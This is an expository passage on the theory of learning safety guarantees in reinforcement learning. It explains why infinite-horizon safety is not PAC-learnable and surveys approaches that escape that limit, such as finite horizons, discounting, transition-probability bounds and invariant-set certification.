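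- The number of samples may grow polynomially with $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but it may not depend on the unknown probabilities.

Under these conditions, a goal is learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has met it. For example, "avoid failure for 100 steps" is learnable, but "always avoid failure" is not.

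A small example shows why. An agent waits in a state with two actions. One leads to a permanently safe state with probability $p$ at each step, the other leads to failure with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Always choosing the right one is perfectly safe, and always choosing the wrong one eventually ends in failure with certainty. Until the learner has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues derive the minimum number of samples:

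$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 samples when $p=0.001$ and 2.3 million when $p=10^{-6}$. Since $p$ is unknown, no sample size chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, but it doesn't imply that a given learned policy is unsafe.

### What escapes the limit

Each solution drops one of the assumptions. The simplest is to guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps. Discounting also works, because a small change in the transition probabilities then changes the value only slightly. But it makes the problem easier by giving later crashes less weight, so a discounted critic can be learnable and still miss a distant crash.

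Deterministic dynamics also avoid this problem, because with finitely many states and actions, trying each action once in each state reveals every transition. In a random environment, it is enough to know a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a related quantity, roughly the time the system needs to settle into its long-run behaviour. Given that time, the paper's algorithm needs only polynomially many samples, but the time can be very long. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a tolerance of 1%, the paper's general upper bound on it is about $10^{12}$ steps.

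*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) drops the finite deadline. Its algorithm learns policies for reaching a target. At stage $k$, it guesses that the smallest transition probability is $1/2^k$, and it tightens its accuracy and confidence at the same rate. With probability one, it returns only optimal policies from some stage on. But that stage depends on the unknown environment, so a designer can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

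An engineer who knows the dynamics can get a guarantee for all time from finite data. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the disturbances are independent and can take every value in a known bounded set, with unknown probabilities. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when the allowed region contains a set that the system never leaves under any possible disturbance. If there is no such set, the system is certain to fail eventually from every starting state.

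This splits the problem into two parts. The first is to find such a set, which requires only the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbance. The second, a finite-horizon problem, is to show from sampled disturbances that the system reaches the set safely within a fixed time with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the method on illustrative examples with polynomial dynamics. The method certifies a system whose controller is already fixed, and one disturbance outside the assumed bounds can void the guarantee.
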